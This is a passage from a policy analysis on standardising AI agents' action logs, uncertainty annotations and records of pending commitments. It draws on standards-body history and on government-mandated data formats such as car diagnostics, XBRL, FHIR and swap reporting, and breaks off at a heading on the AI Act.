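In the model, companies hold out only because their proposals are good. In practice, a large supplier may be able to hold out longer because it needs a standard less, and its proposal may win for that reason.

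### How commercial stakes slowed the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured delays in standard setting at the IETF, using its public archives of drafts and emails. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. Those that became Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision. He measured each group's commercial importance by the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

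Groups with more companies might be slow simply because they work on harder problems. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. His equation was:

`T = αI + βD + τDI + θX + ε`

T is the number of days, I is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document, D is the commercial share, X is the other characteristics of the draft and its group, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The important coefficient, τ, is the extra delay that each percentage point of commercial share adds for standards only.

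Simcoe estimated that each percentage-point increase in the commercial share of working groups delayed a standard by 7.8 days. That share rose by 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies an additional delay of 234 days (30 × 7.8), or about eight months, for a typical standard.

The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that authors moved controversial standards onto the informational track. The total could therefore be between five months and a year. These figures all assume that nobody fights over informational documents. Simcoe's evidence that commercial stakes cause delay is still fairly strong, because the effect survived many changes of method.

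The delays were worst in the application and transport layers, which were closest to the products companies were selling. Agent records belong to the application layer. A working group that adopted a draft in January 2027 and worked at the old average pace would finish in early 2029. No working group has yet adopted the three IETF drafts on agent logs, which are individual submissions. Simcoe excluded such drafts from the study because they rarely lead to a publication.

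### Friendly and demanding bodies

A company that sponsors a format can often choose which standards body to submit it to. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) explain that a demanding body is more likely to refuse the format, but its approval is more persuasive to users.

In a simple version of the model, a format is worth this much to users:

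`U = a + b + c`

Users know the format's general appeal, a, and the sponsor's concessions, c, such as free patent licences. They don't know its hidden quality, b, which the standards body investigates. They adopt the format if they expect U to be at least zero.

Suppose b is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. A friendly body approves any format with a b of at least −6, so it approves 80% of formats, with an average b of 2. A demanding body requires a b of at least 2, so it approves 40%, with an average of 6. A sponsor whose format has an appeal of −1 can use the friendly body, because users expect −1 + 2 = 1. If the appeal is −5, users expect −5 + 2 = −3 and refuse the format, so the sponsor has to try the demanding body or offer concessions worth 3.

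Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory on 59 bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. As predicted, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. The link was stronger in fields with many bodies to choose from. The evidence is limited because the sample contained only surviving bodies and courts might not enforce all of their written rules.

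Patent rules can matter a great deal. Chiao and colleagues describe a case from 1992, when a computer industry body approved a design for connecting parts inside a PC. Members' representatives had certified that they knew of no patents the design would violate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers with the design before Dell, a member, told other companies that they were violating its patent. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent against them.

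### OSI and TCP/IP

The best-known contest between a formal committee and working software was over computer networks. In 1977, British industry representatives proposed a committee within the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write open network standards as an alternative to the closed systems of IBM and the telephone monopolies. The committee produced Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

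IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes how the work slowed. Delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, and IBM's representatives skilfully steered discussions towards their company's interests. Computer engineers wanted a network to send each piece of a message separately, but telephone engineers preferred to set up a connection first. The committee included both options, which made OSI larger and more complicated. It published its general model in 1984, and standards for particular tasks, such as email, came later.

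A much smaller team developed the internet's protocols, TCP/IP. Vint Cerf had led an international group that was trying to agree on a network protocol, but he resigned in 1975 after a committee of telephone engineers rejected the group's proposal. He then worked with Bob Kahn at ARPA, a US defence research agency, where they could develop the protocols with a few contractors.

More governments supported OSI than supported the internet protocols. The Internet Hall of Fame reports that most European governments and the European Commission would not fund internet research. From 15 August 1990, the US government required its agencies to specify OSI protocols when buying network products, according to NIST's *FIPS 146-1*.

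Despite the purchasing rule, agencies kept buying TCP/IP products that already worked, because OSI products were scarce and their options confusing, as History of Computer Communications recounts. Cost also favoured TCP/IP, since companies had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards, while anyone could implement TCP/IP for free.

In May 1994 a federal panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. It recommended that agencies consider technical and market factors as well as formal status (notice reproduced in Medin, *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, 1994). A year later, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the OSI requirement and allowed agencies to use open standards from the IETF and other bodies.

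IEEE Spectrum blames OSI's openness, because anyone with an interest could join the process and slow it down. In a mailing-list reply, *OSI*, the network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) calls this history fairly accurate but thinks it gives too much weight to committee procedure. TCP/IP also had a head start in users, which gave it a stronger network effect. The two explanations are compatible, since every year of delay at OSI gave TCP/IP time to add users.

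TCP/IP had government support too, so its success was not simply a case of the market beating governments. ARPA paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, so working software existed before ARPA made its contractors switch on 1 January 1983. A government that wanted a common format for agent records could likewise pay for free logging software before requiring anyone to use it.

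Informal bodies have procedural fights too. In 1992, internet engineers revolted when their leaders favoured an OSI protocol to fix the internet's shortage of addresses. The IEEE Spectrum article presents this as prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, disagrees in *OSI* (2013), another reply to the article. He recalls that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders selected it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

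### Today's choices for agent records

*AI, web, and standards*, a February 2026 presentation (de Vries, 2026), lists AI work at seven organisations, including the IETF, W3C and the Agentic AI Foundation, which runs MCP. The table compares the main candidates for standardising agent records. SC 42 is the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and JTC 21 is the AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. OpenTelemetry's field names could serve as a standard, although it is not a formal standards body.

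| Body | Who decides | Cost of taking part | Time | Patents | Text | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Board for budget and new projects, maintainers for each specification | Up to $370,000 a year for members | Eight months for MCP's Tasks | Depends on each project's licence | Free | None |
| OpenTelemetry | Maintainers, chosen from contributors | Free | AI fields unfinished after more than two years | Open-source licence | Free | None |
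| IETF | Chairs judge "rough consensus" among participants | Free online discussion, fees for meetings | 774 days on average in Simcoe's study | Participants must disclose, owners may charge | Free | None by itself |
| W3C | Member organisations, by consensus where possible | Fees vary with size and country, community groups are free | Often several years | Royalty-free | Free | None by itself |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | Depends on the national body | Usually planned for up to three years | Owners may charge on reasonable terms | Usually for sale | None by itself, but laws can refer to it |
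| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies, with weighted votes | Depends on the national body | AI Act standards unfinished 33 months after the first request | Owners may charge on reasonable terms | Usually for sale | Presumption of compliance once the Commission cites a standard |

Standards can take longer than planned. Farrell and Simcoe report that IEC standards took an average of 87 months to complete in 1991. By 1999 the IEC was finishing a fifth of its standards in under 36 months.

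Taking part also costs more than the membership fee. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that it costs a medium or large business customer $50,000 a year for each standards body, including salaries and travel. Companies with a product to defend are more likely to pay, so committees tend to have too few customers. The furniture maker could join an IETF mailing list for free, but it probably could not spare an employee to follow the discussion.

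Money buys influence more directly at the Agentic AI Foundation. According to its *Members* page, eight Platinum members have guaranteed board seats, and no more Platinum memberships were available in April 2026. Gold members pay at least $200,000 a year and elect representatives to shared seats. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join as a Silver member for $10,000, or $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation. It can take part in working groups but gets no board seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join for free but have no vote.

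Many companies still consider membership worthwhile, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added 97 members in February. The board also has limited power over specifications, because each project's maintainers decide technical questions. But the board approves new projects, so it could reject a project for a common record format if its largest members disliked the format.

### The inquiry into JTC 21

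JTC 21's standards could carry more legal weight than the others in the table, which makes its membership more controversial. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of the committee's 143 members. According to Euronews (2025), 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society had 9%. National bodies cast the votes, so the count does not show who wins them. It could also understate corporate influence, since consultants do not have to name their clients publicly.

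Outsiders cannot easily check how the committee works. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that only members could see the membership list and minutes, but anyone could apply to take part through a national standards body. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all unfinished projects are confidential.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that large technology companies dominated the work. The organisation said the Commission should apply rules on openness and balance like those for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

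In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and assess the finished standards. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. The Commission also required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they were including small companies and representatives of society. But it described standardisation as a private activity, and said it could not interfere with technical content that met the legal requirements.

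The inquiry was still open on 30 April 2026. That day, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* said that important issues remained after the Commission's detailed response. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had the legal power to demand more openness. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest required access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether this also applied to minutes and lists of participants.

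The dispute matters for agent records because the people who use them are poorly placed to object. An overseer might learn only after a logging standard is finished that it leaves out the spending limit or the cancellation deadline.

### Division of labour or rivalry

It may make sense for several standards bodies to work on agents at once. Simcoe (2013) found that the IETF and W3C specialised in different parts of the internet, which made it easier to adapt the shared technology to new uses. *Standards landscape and liaisons activities* (Gandon, March 2026) proposed that a W3C group coordinate its AI work with the IETF, ISO and the Linux Foundation. Mark Nottingham, who writes about internet standards from experience, argues that collaboration is the norm at the IETF and W3C, even though companies sometimes behave badly. He treats W3C's troubled Web Services project as an exception, brought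 in from outside by corporate interests.

Chiao and colleagues observe that standards bodies often compete because several technologies can usually solve the same problem. This competition makes forum shopping possible. A supplier that disliked one body's definition of a complete log could support another body's easier definition and still advertise that it followed a standard.

One test is whether two bodies are defining the same thing. TRACE and OpenTelemetry partly complement each other, because signed evidence about an agent's hardware can be used alongside field names for its tool calls. But OpenTelemetry and the IETF drafts all describe tool calls, and the formal projects at SC 42 and JTC 21 also deal with logging, so their work on action logs overlaps. This overlap will become harmful if customers have to choose between incompatible definitions, as they once did between OpenTelemetry's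 two predecessors.

The candidate formats have little or no room for common uncertainty annotations and pending commitments, so the main risk is that each standards body will leave them to another.

### A body for each record

The basic action log should stay with OpenTelemetry, whose monitoring software many companies already use. Suppliers have little stake in whether a field is called "tool" or "tool name", so OpenTelemetry should be good enough for settling such questions. The fields that show who authorised an action and what exactly the agent did are more contentious, and the IETF suits them better. It has drafts that cover them, its discussions are public, and customers can join without paying for a vote. However, the IETF process would be slow, taking perhaps two years or more after a working group takes up the drafts. Neither body can give a log legal weight in Europe, so a supplier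 that needs it may also have to follow JTC 21's standard.

**Uncertainty annotations** need a demanding standards body. Suppliers have a strong interest in how a standard defines a correct result, and the false codes in P3P give users good reason to distrust a format that only suppliers have approved. SC 42 is the best current choice because its national bodies can send measurement experts and public researchers as well as companies. Its approval would probably take years, and many users would have to buy the text. SC 42 could also repeat OSI's mistake of writing a detailed standard before anyone has working software. It could reduce this risk by starting with the six minimum fields and testing them on real outcomes from several suppliers.

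For **pending commitments**, the Agentic AI Foundation is the most practical starting point. MCP already tracks unfinished tasks, and an optional extension could add an order number, a cancellation deadline and links to related commitments. Two suppliers could try it without waiting for the rest of the industry, much like the mix of negotiation and action that Farrell and Saloner favour. Customers would have to accept that the largest suppliers can buy the most influence in the foundation. Those suppliers may resist a complete list of unfinished work because it would make it easier for customers to leave. Merchants, which hold the cancellation terms, and banks, which can stop a payment, would also need to take part.

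## Checking the forecast against formats that governments required

Governments, unlike standards bodies, can require suppliers to use a particular format. This power matters most for records that suppliers otherwise have little reason to produce, such as common uncertainty annotations and action-log fields that show who authorised an action.

US governments have required companies to provide records in common formats before. Their rules on car diagnostics, company accounts, health records and derivatives trades all produced large amounts of data, but some of it was much more useful than the rest.

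### Car diagnostics

If a car's emission controls fail, pollution can rise sharply without the driver noticing. The California Air Resources Board's *Technical Status and Revisions to Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements* (2002), a staff report from the state's air pollution regulator, cites an estimate that such faults caused 40–50% of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars with fuel injection. Some carmakers let only their own dealers read the faults a car's computer had detected. Independent garages had to search for faults with voltmeters and vacuum gauges, according to the board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*.

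California's first rule covered only a few components. In 1989 the board adopted a broader one, OBD II (for "on-board diagnostics"), which applied to all new cars from the 1996 model year. It works roughly like this:

1. The car's computer tests nearly every part that can affect emissions.
2. If it finds the same fault on two separate drives, it usually turns on a warning light and stores a fault code.
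3. A mechanic plugs a scan tool into a standard socket and reads the code.

The board decided what cars had to report and left most of the technical details to SAE, an engineers' association that writes standards. SAE's standards defined the socket, the messages and the shared fault codes. The board later wrote that most of these standards might not have existed without its rule. It also cited some of them while they were still drafts, so SAE's engineers knew what the board would accept.

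According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1996), the federal rule of February 1993 let carmakers comply by following California's rule. The EPA later extended this arrangement indefinitely (Federal Register, 2003). Nearly all cars sold in the United States now meet California's requirements, so one state effectively set a national format.

OBD II cost little because most of the work was in software. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet* gives a federal estimate of $61 per car in 1996. By 2002 more than 70 million American vehicles had the system, which at that price would total about $4.3 billion.

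States also used the data in vehicle inspections. Seven did so before January 2002 and nine more soon followed, according to NACAA, an association of air pollution agencies. California now inspects most cars from the 2000 model year onwards mainly through the socket, without measuring the exhaust.

The weakest part was communication between cars and scan tools. Carmakers could choose among four protocols, so a scan tool had to try each in turn and sometimes could not connect. In 2002 the board's staff proposed requiring a single protocol for all cars from the 2008 model year, which was 19 years after the original rule.

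### Company accounts

In January 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told companies to add machine-readable tags to the figures in their financial statements. It chose XBRL, a format that companies could already use voluntarily. With a standard tag for "gross profit", for example, a program can find that figure in every company's report without a person copying it out.

The largest companies started in 2009, other large ones in 2010 and the rest in 2011. The SEC expected this schedule to give software companies time to build tools. Outside firms offering to prepare the filings grew in number from 11 in 2009 to about 34 in 2013, according to the SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014). Companies paid for the work whether they hired one of these firms or did it themselves.

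Compliance was quick, but the early data was poor. *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) cites a study that compared filings up to September 2009 with the published accounts and found errors in about a quarter of them. The magazine CFO reported that an automated check in 2010 found 18,695 mistakes among more than 1.6 million tagged facts, an error rate of just over 1%. The average filing contained about 470 facts, and therefore five or six mistakes. If each of the eight fields in an action log had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 8% of entries would contain a mistake.

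Investors were slow to use the data. CFO reported that, almost four years after the rule, fewer than 10% of the investors and analysts in a Columbia Business School survey were using the data, although the survey covered only 26 people.

Bhattacharya and colleagues used trading records from 982 institutions to compare how large and small ones responded to annual reports before and after companies adopted XBRL. The small institutions improved more, both in how promptly they traded and in how well they chose shares. However, the paper cites earlier research that found the information gap between institutions and individual investors had widened. XBRL seems to have helped people who understood the data but lacked the staff to collect it by hand. Similarly, common agent logs would help the furniture maker only if it could buy software to interpret them.

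### Health records

A 2009 US law offered hospitals and doctors subsidies to install electronic health record systems, and the payments eventually exceeded $30 billion. Most hospitals installed one, but many of the systems exchanged data badly because the subsidies rewarded having records more than sharing them.

Congress responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. It banned information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health data. A 2020 federal rule gave makers of certified record software until the end of 2022 to offer a standard interface for apps. The rule named an existing standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). The government had already funded projects that tried out such interfaces.

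In 2021, 55% of hospitals used FHIR to give patients access to their records through apps, according to PatientEngagementHIT, a trade news site. The share rose to two in three in 2022, according to ONC, the federal office for health technology, but had reached only 70% by 2024, according to *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain* (Becker's Hospital Review). Most of the increase came in 2022, the year of the software makers' deadline, which suggests that putting the duty on them was effective. *Patient Engagement Capabilities Among Hospitals* (ASTP, 2025) found that small, rural and independent hospitals still lagged in 2024.

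These figures count hospitals that offer access, even if few patients use it. They also provide little information about larger exports. The US agency that runs Medicare uses a bulk version of FHIR to send insurance claims to doctors, but this capability is uneven in practice, according to SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### Derivatives trades

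A swap is a contract in which two parties agree to exchange payments over time. For example, the furniture maker might pay a bank a fixed interest rate for five years and receive a variable one. Because a swap is a kind of pending commitment, swap reports are the closest match among these cases for an agent's records of pending commitments.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators could not see who owed what to whom. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that companies should report all privately traded derivatives, which include swaps. Congress put this into US law in 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, published its *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* in January 2012. About a year later, the first companies began reporting their trades to databases called swap data repositories.

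In March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in the files (Route Fifty, 2013). This was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose positions had cost the bank more than $6 billion the year before. Stinson's *CFTC’s Initial Attempts At Data Collection Fail*, a law firm's summary of the speech, says that the CFTC had rushed out its rule without specifying the data format companies had to use.

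Without a common format, adding up figures from different banks can give the wrong total. If one bank reports a €40 million swap as "40", in millions, and another reports an identical swap as "40,000,000", a program that adds the two figures gets €40,000,040 instead of €80 million.

More than a year after reporting began, the CFTC still could not use the data to measure risk in the market, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*. After more than four years, the data on commodity swaps had worsened, and a manager at one swap dealer called it "completely unusable" (quoted in DeFrancesco's *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp*).

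International regulators meanwhile agreed on common definitions for the main fields and on a way to give each trade a unique identifier. The CFTC rewrote its rules in 2020 along these lines. Companies had to follow the new format from December 2022, almost ten years after the first reports, and many had to change reporting systems they had already paid for.

### The four cases side by side

| | Car diagnostics | Company accounts | Health records | Derivatives trades |
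|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Hidden faults that independent garages could not easily read | Figures that people had to copy by hand | Systems that exchanged data badly | Regulators could not see who owed what |
| Who issued the rule | California, then the EPA | SEC | US health department | CFTC |
| Standard | SAE wrote most of it for the rule | Existing format | Existing format | No common format at first |
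| From rule to wide compliance | Seven years | Two and a half years | Four years to 70% of hospitals | One year to the first reports, almost eleven to common fields |
| Cost | About $61 per car | Tagging work, often by outside firms | More than $30 billion in earlier subsidies, plus software changes | Reporting systems, then changes to them |
| Data quality | Mostly good, but some cars hard to read | Errors in about a quarter of early filings | Uneven for bulk exports | Too poor to measure risk for years |
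| Who used the data | Mechanics and inspectors | Some investors, and the SEC | Patients and health software | Regulators, with difficulty |

Swap reporting started about a year after the rule that required it, but took the longest to become useful. Carmakers had seven years to comply, which gave SAE time to define the diagnostic socket and codes before most cars needed them.

### Complying on paper

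Companies often supply what a rule requires and little more. In 2002 some dealers' scan tools could read more than 300 measurements from a car, but the rule guaranteed only 15 to 20 of them to everyone else. Digital Health Insights reports that 81% of hospitals supported the required app access by 2024, but only 56% let patients import records from other healthcare organisations, which was optional. If a supplier of agents is allowed to leave out the spending limit, it will probably do so. An overseer can check for this by counting how often each optional field is filled in.

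An empty field can also be ambiguous. Drivers learned to erase fault codes before an inspection by disconnecting the battery, so a car with no codes might be in good order or might not have tested itself yet. OBD II therefore includes readiness flags, which show whether each major test is complete, incomplete or not applicable. Tests also showed as incomplete for honest drivers whose garage had just cleared the memory after a repair, and the board's staff proposed recording the distance driven since the memory was cleared. A list of pending commitments needs something similar, so that when the timber agent's list is empty, the overseer can tell whether nothing is pending or the agent never kept a list.

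**Private extensions** cause trouble when a company uses its own field in place of a shared one. Carmakers could invent fault codes if SAE had none that fitted, but independent garages found those codes harder to interpret. The SEC also lets a company create a custom tag only if no standard tag fits, but Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of the custom tags in a sample of early filings were unnecessary. For example, a company might create a tag for "gross margin" although the standard tag for "gross profit" means the same thing.

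Large companies gradually used fewer custom tags, but in 2013 small companies used them at almost twice the rate of large ones, although their accounts should have been simpler. Among small companies whose tags were mostly custom, 64% used the same few outside firms, so those firms' software was probably responsible for much of the problem. The average rate for annual reports has hardly changed since, at 18% in 2017 according to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) and 17% in 2024 according to XBRL US (2025).

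Some custom tags are legitimate, and the SEC's staff found that large companies generally used them properly. So the number of private fields in an agent's log is only a rough warning sign. The overseer also needs to know whether a shared field would have worked instead. A shared field probably would have worked if, for example, three suppliers each invented a different name for the last moment to cancel an order.

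A correctly formatted record can also be wrong. Compliance Week's *Errors persist into 2014 year-end XBRL filings* describes a common mistake in which a company means to report 325 million but files 325,000. The number is in the right field and format, so it passes a simple check. If the timber agent's €40,000 order were logged as €40, it would not trigger an alert for large orders.

Some false records are deliberate. A dishonest inspector could test a clean car and enter the identification number of a dirty one. The board's staff proposed storing the number in the car's computer, so that the inspector's equipment could read it together with the test results. A supplier of agents could cheat similarly by showing an auditor logs from a better version of its agent. The system that runs the agent should therefore supply the version number, rather than a person entering it on a form.

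A report that nobody reads tends to stay wrong, because nobody complains about the mistakes. A regulator can watch for this by asking which decisions the records have changed. OBD II data affects whether a driver may have to repair a car to pass an inspection, but swap data had no similarly clear effect on decisions in its first years.

Records that nobody reads at first can still become useful later. In *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, Lugo describes a test on 5,000 annual reports in which AI made far fewer mistakes extracting figures from XBRL than from plain text or ordinary web pages. Monitoring programs that use AI could also read far more agent logs than a human overseer, so the danger of logs going unread may be smaller than it was for accounts.

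### Tests and penalties that changed behaviour

The clearest measured improvement came from free checking software. An industry committee published rules that detect impossible values in XBRL filings, such as a negative number where only a positive one makes sense. Errors in the data covered by the first set of rules fell by 64%, according to CFA Institute's *SEC Filers' Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016). The checks were voluntary, and some companies still did not use them, according to XBRL US's *Check Your Work*. The checks also could not detect a plausible but false number.

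In 2002 the board's staff proposed that carmakers test the connection between cars and scan tools on one production car for each version of the software, using equipment that followed the standards exactly. SAE International published a conformance test for this connection, *OBD II Compliance Test Cases*, in August 2004. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, maintains software for the test and has typically released four to seven software updates a year. The test did not remove every problem. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *On-Board Diagnostic Test Reference* still has special instructions for cars that are hard to inspect.

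The staff also proposed that carmakers test the content by putting faults into one to three production cars a year and checking that the computer detected nearly every fault. The staff had noticed that carmakers' own tests focused more on false alarms, which annoy customers, than on missed faults. To encourage honest testing, the proposal would let carmakers ask for leniency on mistakes they reported themselves, but would treat mistakes the board found later as violations.

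A similar test could work for agents. An overseer could give the timber agent a hundred practice orders, ten of which have a hidden problem, such as a supplier that does not exist. The overseer could then check whether the agent was less confident about those ten. Without a requirement to run this test, companies that sell agents would probably test mainly for good orders that their agents delayed.

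Penalties had mixed results. The US government alleged that Toyota had sold 2.2 million cars without disclosing limits on their test for fuel vapour leaks. It also alleged that software stopped two 1997 models from storing a readiness code after a full test. The EPA estimated that the settlement cost Toyota $34 million, of which only $500,000 was a civil penalty. The rest came from other obligations, such as longer warranties.

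In another case the board failed to get a recall of cars whose diagnostics broke the rule, because the cars met the exhaust limits on average. Its staff then proposed separate enforcement procedures that would treat faulty diagnostics as a violation in themselves. A supplier with missing logs could similarly argue that none of its agents' orders had gone wrong, so a rule on agent records would have to penalise the missing logs themselves.

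For health records, the certification deadline probably did more to increase FHIR use than the threat of fines. Software makers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for information blocking, but the government could not enforce these fines until September 2023, after most of the recorded rise in use.

Human review also helps. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) concludes that excessive custom tags reflect poor disclosure and that SEC reviews reduce the problem. Auditors could add another check, but CFA Institute's *For the EU, Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021) explains that the rules at the time required them to examine only the human-readable part of a filing, not the tags. Audits of agents could have the same gap if auditors checked only the overseer's screen and not the log behind it.

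### What a rule could add for each record

For the **action log**, a rule would matter most for the principal, the authority and the full arguments. Like fault codes, these are fields that suppliers can record without much expense but may prefer to keep outsiders from reading. The car and XBRL cases suggest that a rule could bring such fields into most products in roughly two to seven years, provided it named a format and a test. That is better than the forecast for these fields without outside pressure.

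**Uncertainty annotations** have no close match, because none of the four rules required companies to report probabilities. The nearest is the board's 2002 proposal to count how often each diagnostic test runs in ordinary driving and set a minimum rate, with carmakers collecting early figures from at least 30 cars. A regulator could similarly require an agent's supplier to report how often the agent's confident claims turned out to be right, but 30 cases would be too few to show whether the agent's confidence figures were calibrated. The rule would also have to define "right", so the forecast for this record improves only slightly.

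For **pending commitments**, the swap reports show the risk of setting a deadline before agreeing on the fields. Regulators could avoid the worst problems by requiring only a few fields at first, such as a shared order number, the amount, the due date and the last moment to cancel. Payments are the obvious place to start, because banks already keep records that could confirm whether the money moved.

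### Faster changes and vaguer events

The main weakness of these comparisons is that the earlier rules covered events that changed slowly and had fairly clear definitions. Engineers could say when many car parts had failed, because OBD II often defined failure as emissions above 1.5 times the legal limit. Accountants had defined gross profit long before anyone tagged it. No such definition exists for whether an agent found a good offer or whether its promise to "sort out the delivery" is complete.

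The regulators also had fewer companies to deal with, or a convenient point at which to enforce their rules. In 2002 only 34 companies made the cars and vans that California certified, and the board could keep a car off the market until it complied. By contrast, thousands of companies can build an agent from someone else's model, and a customer can change what the agent does by connecting a new tool long after any test by the supplier.

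Even for cars, the definitions needed regular updates. The California Air Resources Board amended OBD II in 1991, 1993, 1994, 1996 and 1998, according to its *On-Board Diagnostics II (OBD II) Regulatory Review* (1999). Agent formats change much faster. The meaning of the reply to a cancellation request in the Model Context Protocol changed within eight months, so a rule that took seven years to apply, as OBD II did, could require definitions that nobody used any more. A rule could instead refer to the latest version of a standard, but then the companies that control the standard could change what the law required.

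## Choosing a regulatory lever

A government that wants common agent records has at least six levers, and it does not have to begin by requiring a format. The best choice depends mainly on whether suppliers face a coordination problem or get too little private benefit from adopting. The table lists the levers from lightest to strongest.

| Lever | Does it solve a coordination problem? | Does it make up for missing private benefit? | How it can fail |
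|---|---|---|---|
| Convening and funding | Often | Only as far as the money goes | The talks produce a text that nobody uses, or the funding stops |
| Government purchasing | Yes, by giving early adopters a customer | Yes, for suppliers that sell to governments | Agencies buy other products, or each agency writes its own list |
| Legal protection for following a standard | Partly, by pointing everyone to the same text | Partly, for suppliers the law covers | The standard is late or vague |
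| Duty to keep and hand over logs in any format | No | Yes, for collecting the data | Every log is complete, but no program can read them all |
| Duty to use a named format | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is large enough | The law freezes a poor format, or companies comply only on paper |
| Duty to interoperate | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is large enough | Suppliers build bad connections, or the wrong people get access |

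### Talks, grants and contracts

The United States is trying the lightest regulatory lever. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme, begun on 17 February 2026, that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST first invited comments on agent security, due on 9 March, and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation, due on 2 April. It also planned meetings from April onwards about what stops particular industries from adopting AI.

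The announcement does not mention logging. The work on identity and authorisation could still help, because today's log formats are weakest at recording who an agent acted for and with what permission. But the initiative does not oblige suppliers to record this information. Singapore's 2026 report on agents is more specific about logs but is also non-binding.

Funding can bring in people who would otherwise stay away. Through a programme called StandICT, the European Commission has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts to work on international standards. That is about €7,800 each, far less than the $50,000 a year that membership of one standards body can cost a business customer. Such a grant might pay for an overseer from a small company to comment on a draft, but not to follow a committee for years.

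Government purchasing gives suppliers a commercial reason to adopt a standard. Its main weakness, as the OSI network standards showed, is that agencies will buy something else if the required products are scarce or confusing. A public buyer of AI agents could reduce this risk by asking for a few fields that suppliers can already produce, such as the principal and the spending limit. It would also need to use the same list as other public buyers.

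### What legal protection is worth

A legal presumption of compliance saves a company legal work and testing, and its effect on adoption depends on how much it saves.

Take the version of the six-supplier game in which adopting costs 8 and earns 1 for each other adopter, and suppose that following the standard saves each supplier 4 in compliance costs. Like the cheaper programming discussed earlier, this turns a lack of private benefit into a coordination problem. If a supplier thinks each of the others will adopt with probability q, it expects:

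`5q − 8 + 4 = 5q − 4`

So the supplier will adopt only if q is above 0.8. Legal protection therefore works best alongside talks that let suppliers learn each other's plans. The protection does not help a supplier that the law does not cover.

### Three kinds of duty

A duty to keep logs in any format can also make a common format cheaper to adopt. Suppose 5 of the 8 units of cost are for collecting and storing the data, and 3 are for writing it in the common format. Once the law requires suppliers to keep the data, adopting the format costs each of them only 3 more. If all six adopt it, each gains 2.

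The same duty can have the opposite effect if suppliers build their own storage and dashboards first, because they would have to replace these later. A government could limit this by making suppliers document their formats from the start, so that others can write adapters.

Requiring suppliers to use a named format removes the guesswork, because the rule applies to all six on the same day. But the choice of format can favour particular companies. For example, a law that named TRACE would push buyers towards computers with chips from the few makers whose technology the first version of TRACE supports.

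A duty to interoperate goes further, because it covers how a system uses records as well as how it writes them. The furniture maker's invoice agent would have to accept the timber agent's order number and check at noon whether the order was still in force.

The EU's Data Act contains a mild form of this duty. It requires cloud services to help customers switch to a competitor, including by letting them export data that their use of the service has produced. The Act excludes the provider's trade secrets, so a supplier might try to withhold part of an agent's memory by claiming it is a trade secret. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the Data Act among the laws that suppliers of agents must follow alongside the AI Act.

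### What the AI Act requires

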